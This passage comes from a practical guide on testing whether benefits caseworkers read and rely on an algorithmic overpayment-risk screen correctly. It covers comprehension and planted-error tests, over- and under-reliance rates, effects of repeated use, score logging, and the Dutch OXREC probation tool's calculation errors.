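| Found in the file (written by software) | According to her new employer, she started on 24 February (letter of 3 March, page 2) |
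| Possible explanation (written by software, unconfirmed) | The two employers may be her old job and her new one |
| Missing from the file | March payslip; leaving date for the old job |
| More | How the office calculated the rates; instructions for use |

The line about the second employer is the most useful. That entry added 18 points, so without it the claim would score 56 and drop into the medium band. A phone call about the leaving date might settle the question. The original entry contained the same information but was phrased as an accusation that she "probably has two jobs".

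The new version is several times longer, which matters to someone with forty claims to review. She can get the main points from the first three rows and use the rest when she checks the claim. The new version also can't show her anything the software missed in a letter it could read, so she should open the important documents herself before she stops a payment.

Suppose she calls and learns that the old job ended on 21 February. She corrects the entry, and the screen changes from 30% to 10%. The office should keep both versions and record when she saw each one. If she had already stopped the payment, a tribunal would need to know that the screen showed 30% when she did it.

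## Test whether the display works and keep checking it

A benefits office that has rewritten its screen can find out what caseworkers will do with it before anyone uses it on a real claim. The test that takes the least work is asking caseworkers to explain the screen. The next is asking them to predict how it would change with new information, and the one that takes the most work is having them decide claims whose right answers the office already knows. It makes sense to run the tests in that order, since a screen that people misread isn't ready for a long trial.

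### Ask caseworkers what the screen means

Comprehension questions should be open, because a multiple-choice question puts the right answer in front of someone who didn't have it. The caseworker should be able to look at the screen while she answers, as she would at work. For the claim that scored 74, the office could ask:

| Question | Acceptable answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the screen predict? | That the office will turn out to have paid her too much | That she is hiding income |
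| Over what period? | 12 months | This month |
| Of 100 claims like this one, how many would have an overpayment? | About 30 | "Most of them", or 10 |
| What could make the figure wrong for her? | The second employer may be an old job | "AI can make mistakes" |

Testing a screen with 20 caseworkers is enough to find the worst misunderstandings but not to prove that the screen is clear. If 18 of the 20 give the right rate, the share of all caseworkers who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

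The test should include any other scores the reviewer sees in the same week. Dutch probation officers use several risk tools, and *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, points out that their labels don't match. "High" starts at a 50% chance of reoffending on OXREC, the general tool, but at 19.6% on STATIC-99R, a tool for men who have committed sexual offences, and the officer sees only the label. An officer could explain each screen correctly and still think "high" means the same thing on both.

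### Ask what would change the output

For the prediction test, the office changes one fact and asks the caseworker what the screen would then show. If the March payslip arrived, the claim would drop to the medium band and the rate to 10%. If the claimant changed her phone number, nothing would change. The office should include some facts the system can't use, such as what the claimant said in an interview. A caseworker who expects the interview to move the score is making the same kind of mistake as the Douglas County teams who thought their tool used criminal records.

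A good result here doesn't show that people will decide well. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals and had a simulated AI judge whether the fat content was above a given level. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The 183 people who had to predict the AI's answers were right 64% of the time with either explanation.

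Other participants made the decision themselves, with the AI's help. When the AI was wrong, those who saw similar meals got the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw ingredients. A developer who ran only the prediction test would have concluded that the two displays were equally good.

### Plant errors in cases with known answers

The decision test uses claims that investigators have already settled, so the office knows whether each one had an overpayment. The set includes some claims that the system got wrong. If there are too few of these, the office can plant errors, which should resemble real ones, such as an outdated employer record or an unscanned payslip. The file must contain something that contradicts the wrong output. Otherwise, a caseworker has no reason to doubt the output and could reject it only by luck.

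The office shouldn't tell caseworkers how many errors the test contains or put all the errors at the end, and it should give caseworkers as much time as they have on an ordinary day. A test with many errors may make them more suspicious than they are at work, but this is hard to avoid because a test with only three errors can't measure much.

In the test, caseworkers should give both a probability and a decision. Fogliato and colleagues asked for both in their re-arrest experiment and found that people moved their risk estimates substantially towards the tool's but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions to match the tool's. If the experiment had recorded only the yes-or-no answers, the tool would have seemed to have almost no effect. The office should also time each case separately, because many participants in the experiment took long breaks, which made their total time a poor measure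 of how long they spent on each case.

Asking people to think aloud during the test may change what they do. When Buçinca and colleagues tried it with 11 people, most of them preferred the explanation favored by people in the prediction test, not the one favored by people making decisions. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. Comprehension questions could easily have the same effect, so the caseworkers who take the decision test should not be the ones who answer those questions.

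### Count both kinds of mistake

Some researchers measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, as *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, notes. As rates, these are:

- over-reliance rate = wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs
- under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose the office tests two displays on the same 200 cases, and the system is right on 160 of them. Each case has a yes-or-no answer, so anyone who rejects a wrong output reaches the right answer.

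| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 160) | 150 | 140 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 40) | 30 | 16 |
| Correct final decisions (of 200) | 150 + 10 = 160 (80%) | 140 + 24 = 164 (82%) |
| Over-reliance rate | 30/40 = 75% | 16/40 = 40% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10/160 = 6.25% | 20/160 = 12.5% |

Caseworkers are almost equally accurate with the two displays, but they make very different mistakes. With Display B, they follow 14 fewer wrong outputs, which cuts over-reliance nearly in half, but reject 10 more correct ones, which doubles under-reliance.

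Whether A or B is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. If both do equal harm, B is slightly better. If rejecting a right output does more than 1.4 times as much harm as following a wrong one (14 ÷ 10), A is better. The office should also calculate each rate separately for each answer the system gives, because following a wrong "overpayment" may stop a correct payment, while following a wrong "no overpayment" costs the office money.

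The choice also depends on how often the system is wrong in real use. In the test, it was wrong in 20% of cases. If it is wrong on only 5% of real claims and the two rates stay the same, caseworkers would make about 97 mistakes in 1,000 claims with A and 139 with B. B leads to fewer mistakes only if the system is wrong more than about 15% of the time. An office that plants extra errors in its test should apply the two rates to the system's real error rate before it chooses.

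The difference of 2 percentage points in accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the office can learn almost nothing from it. The 35-point difference in over-reliance is much less likely to be due to chance, although with only 40 wrong outputs the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 to 55 points. Even these ranges are too narrow if a few caseworkers made most of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

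### Include a group that decides without the system

The office can't tell from these figures whether the system helps. To find out, it needs some caseworkers to decide the same cases from the file alone. If those caseworkers get 158 of the 200 cases right, both displays are a little better than no system, but if they get 170 right, both displays are making decisions worse.

Comparing caseworkers with the system alone is just as important and needs no extra people. Someone who accepted every output would be right on 160 cases, the same number as caseworkers with display A. Review with display A therefore adds nothing to accuracy, and the office may be paying forty people just to accept the system's outputs.

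A group without the system also shows how much of the measured over-reliance is coincidence. Suppose these caseworkers, who never see the system's output, give the same wrong answer as the system in 6 of the 40 cases where it is wrong. Then about 15 percentage points of display A's 75% over-reliance rate would probably have occurred without the system.

In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people working alone judged 46% of the meals correctly, and people who saw the AI's recommendations judged 72% correctly, so the AI helped. But the researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation.

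### Why satisfaction and trust ratings aren't enough

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a subjective attitude towards a system and reliance as what people do case by case, and recommends treating reliance separately. Trust ratings are easy to collect, and vendors like to quote them, but they don't measure reliance. A caseworker can trust a system because it tends to agree with her, without having checked whether either of them is right.

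In the experiment on meals, people who decided with the AI's help trusted it more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. But they also missed more of the AI's errors when using it. Buçinca and colleagues cite another experiment, by Lakkaraju and Bastani, in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports something similar in another nutrition task. People who trusted the AI more, or liked it more, did worse when it was wrong. People who found the task mentally demanding were better at identifying the source of carbohydrates when the AI got it wrong. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a more demanding display would help.

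In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust correlated positively with how often people followed the AI's advice (0.425), but explained only about 18% of the variation. They also report negative correlations within each of the three groups. Those are hard to reconcile with a positive overall correlation when the groups followed the advice about equally often, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure.

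Ratings are still useful because caseworkers will probably find ways to avoid a screen they hate, and their complaints may point to a confusing label. The office should collect ratings alongside the two reliance rates, but should not let a good rating make up for a bad rate.

### Separate poor reliance from poor information

The over-reliance rate can be unfair to reviewers. If a system is right on 90% of one type of claim and nothing in the file shows which 10% are wrong, the sensible policy is to follow it every time. Reviewers who do so would have an over-reliance rate of 100% for those claims.

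*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. It uses only cases where the reviewer's own answer, recorded before she sees the output, differs from the system's. The *reliance level* is the share of these cases in which she switches to the system's answer. The paper compares her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

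To apply this to the 200 cases, suppose the caseworkers' own answers match the system's in 130 cases, of which 124 are right and 6 wrong. The other 70 cases are disagreements, and they fall into two kinds that a caseworker could learn to recognise:

| Kind of claim | Disagreements | System right | Caseworker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable work history | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Recent change of job | 30 | 6 | 24 |

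The ideal decision-maker follows the system on the 40 stable claims and keeps her own answer on the other 30. She gets 124 + 30 + 24 = 178 right, and her reliance level is 40/70, or 57%. Someone who doesn't look at individual cases can do no better than accept every output, which gives 160. Choosing well between the two answers could therefore add at most 18 correct decisions.

With display A, caseworkers follow the system in 50 of the 70 disagreements, 10 more than they should. An ideal decision-maker forced to follow it 50 times would still get 172 right. The 6 decisions lost between 178 and 172 are the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely. The 12 lost between 172 and the actual 160 are the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong claims. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the possible gain, here 18, to make experiments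 comparable.)

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the system when they disagreed | 50 of 70 | 26 of 70 |
| Best possible result at that level | 172 | 171 |
| Actual result | 160 | 164 |
| Reliance loss | 6 | 7 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 7 |

By this measure, Display B's caseworkers rely on the system too little, even though they follow 40% of its wrong outputs. Telling them to be more sceptical would be the wrong advice. They need to know that the system is usually right about people with a stable work history. Display A's caseworkers mostly need to know which claims the system gets wrong, so a warning such as "Recent change of job: check the dates yourself" would help them more than a general one about automation bias.

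The distinction changes how one reads earlier research. Bansal and colleagues thought that explanations hadn't helped in their experiment because people relied on the AI too much. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school questions from that experiment, they found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often but lost very little by doing so; most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than people at that task that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers, so no display could have done well on the test.

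This method needs more data than the simple rates. Every file is different, so an analyst can find a pattern afterward that no caseworker could have known, and set the ideal too high. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit. Recording an answer first may also change how people use the output. I would start with the two simple rates and add this analysis when the office has to decide what to fix.

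### What a single session misses

A caseworker may read the screen carefully on her first day but only glance at it by her hundredth. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic help in which at least some people used the system more than once. Only 51 of those trials examined whether the effect of that help changed with use or persisted after people lost access.

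They define four effects. Suppose that in week 12 of a trial, four groups of caseworkers decide similar claims:

| Group in week 12 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had the system | 79% |
| Gets it for the first time this week | 83% |
| Has had it since week 1 | 77% |
| Had it for 11 weeks and lost it this week | 74% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, 83 − 79 = +4 percentage points, and is the only effect a one-day study would have measured. The *habituation effect* is the further change from regular use, 77 − 83 = −6 points. Together they make up the *global effect* of −2 points, the net change for the office once use is regular. The *skilling effect* is 74 − 79 = −5 points, which shows that caseworkers have become worse at deciding alone.

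If a system does harm at first and helps later, caseworkers should practise on closed claims before using it on open ones. If it helps at first and then stops helping, caseworkers may have begun to accept everything or to ignore everything. Evaluators can't tell which from the numbers alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews.

To measure all four effects, they propose a trial in which some people always have the system, some never do, and some gain it and others lose it at staggered dates. Their example has 20 decision-makers over five periods. The system should calculate its recommendation even when people can't see it, so that researchers can measure how often people reach the same decision on their own.

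Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether to show the output, as the Dane County trial did by using odd and even case numbers. A judge who sees a score in every second case gets used to scores more slowly than one who always sees them, so these trials can misestimate the effect of always showing the output. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people gradually agree with the system more. If the system is right 80% of the time and constant use eventually raises agreement by 20 percentage points, a long trial that showed the output in half of the cases would understate its effect on accuracy by 6 points. Imai and colleagues looked for effects of one case on the next in Dane County and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect them.

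The staggered design gives less precise estimates because each comparison uses only some of the participants. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with at least 175 decision-makers when the bias was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. An office with forty caseworkers has too few people to reach either threshold, but it can introduce the system in two waves several months apart and give everyone a fresh set of planted errors after three months. If caseworkers share a room and talk about the system, whole teams should start together.

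### Log what appeared on the screen

Once the system is in use, the office should store the score the system calculated and exactly what each caseworker saw, with the time and software version. The displayed score can differ from the calculated one, as Allegheny County found when a fault caused its call screeners to see wrong scores.

Checking that the screen matches the stored result isn't enough, because the calculation itself may be wrong. OXREC, the Dutch probation service's general tool, estimates the chance that someone will reoffend within two years, and the result informs the service's advice to prosecutors and judges. Inspectors examined it in 2025 and found that the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners since its introduction in 2018. It also used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the weight for drug problems. The screen and the stored result would have matched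 for all seven years, so comparing them would not have revealed either error.

The inspectors simulated every possible combination of inputs and estimated that about 21% of general reoffending scores would have fallen in a different risk band if the service had used the tool as its developers intended. About 14% were too low and 7% too high. These figures also include the effects of other problems, such as treating everyone as free of serious mental illness. Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* reports that the service uses OXREC about 44,000 times a year, so if the simulation resembles real cases, more than 9,000 people a year got the wrong band. The inspectors didn't examine how much this changed the advice or the sentences.

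Probation officers could hardly have noticed. The estimates that were too low were off by about 5 percentage points on average, and nobody can tell from one person's file that a 34% should have been a 39%. What was missing was a separate calculation to compare with. For the benefits claim, the office would keep three numbers:

| Recalculated separately from the file | Stored by the system | Shown to the caseworker | Where to look |
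|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 74 | 56 | The screen or the transfer to it |
| 74 | 56 | 56 | The formula or the data going into it |
| 74 | 74 | 74 | Nothing wrong with the calculation, but an entry may still be false |

Someone other than the original programmer should write the separate calculation from the published formula. If the vendor keeps the formula secret, the contract should require it to supply test cases with the correct scores.

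### Watch overrides by score and group

An overall override rate can look healthy while hiding large differences between groups of claims. Suppose caseworkers reject 75 of 1,000 recommendations (7.5%), including 30 of the 100 about self-employed people (30%) but only 45 of the other 900 (5%). The system may be bad at judging irregular income, caseworkers may distrust self-employed people, or both. The office should check the direction of these overrides and then have an experienced colleague decide a random sample of the claims again without seeing the score or the first decision. The sample should include claims on which caseworkers agreed with the system, because those include any errors by the system that caseworkers accepted.

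The office should also check the override rate for each range of scores. If caseworkers reject recommendations scored 95 as often as those scored 71, they probably aren't using the score to judge how strong the case is. The office should investigate sudden changes as well. If overrides drop from 8% to 1% in the week after an update, the most likely causes are a new default setting or a reject button that caseworkers can't find.

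Low override rates are weaker evidence that a tool's scores are right if management pushes staff to agree with them. The Dutch inspectors found that in some situations the probation service encouraged staff to adopt the tool's result. Staff heard in an internal podcast that their own judgement without OXREC was no better than tossing a coin.

### Retest after each change

The inspectors recommend checking the software again after every change to an algorithm. A display can also need new tests when the code has not changed. In the Dutch version of OXREC, 11 of the 13 entries were defined differently from how the developers had defined them. For instance, voluntary work counted as employment, although the original required paid work. The display will mislead a caseworker who enters data under one definition and reads a rate based on another, even if it passed every test.

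| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout | Comprehension test; decision test if the rate, recommendation or warnings moved |
| Model, threshold or source of data | Separate calculation, outcome rates for each band, prediction and decision tests |
| Definition of an entry | Outcome rates and prediction test |
| Kinds of people who claim | Outcome rates by group, and planted errors about the new group |
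| Nothing for six months | A short decision test with new errors |

Repeating every test after a trivial edit would soon exhaust people's patience. But the office should keep the old test cases, so that it can compare results before and after a change, and add new ones so that caseworkers don't just remember the answers. The results would also be useful evidence if the final European standard on human oversight keeps the draft's heading on testing for automation bias.

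### When there is no correct answer

Some decisions can't be checked against a single correct answer the way a suspected overpayment can. A university, for example, chooses a class with several aims in mind. Similarly, Fogliato and colleagues found that real sentencing decisions depended on the seriousness of the crime as well as the likelihood of another arrest. A test that scored judges by whether the offender was later arrested would count weighing seriousness as a mistake.

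The comprehension and prediction tests still work because there is a correct answer about what a score means, even if there isn't one about whom the university should admit. The reliance rates can't be calculated because nobody can say which outputs were wrong.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring *algorithmic sensitivity* instead, which is how much a decision about the same person depends on whether the reviewer sees a more or less favourable score. In their admissions experiment, they randomly showed officers scores from one of two equally accurate models. If the university admits 12% of applicants shown with the higher score and 8% of similar applicants shown with the lower one, a third of the admissions in the first group depend on an arbitrary choice of model, which would be a problem however one defines a good student.

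Low sensitivity is a good result only if reviewers are also using the score, so a third group should see no score. An office can add a simpler check by giving the same file to two reviewers who don't confer. If they agree more often when both see the score, the display has made decisions more consistent. But it may have done so by causing both to overlook the same thing, so the office will need to read their reasons.
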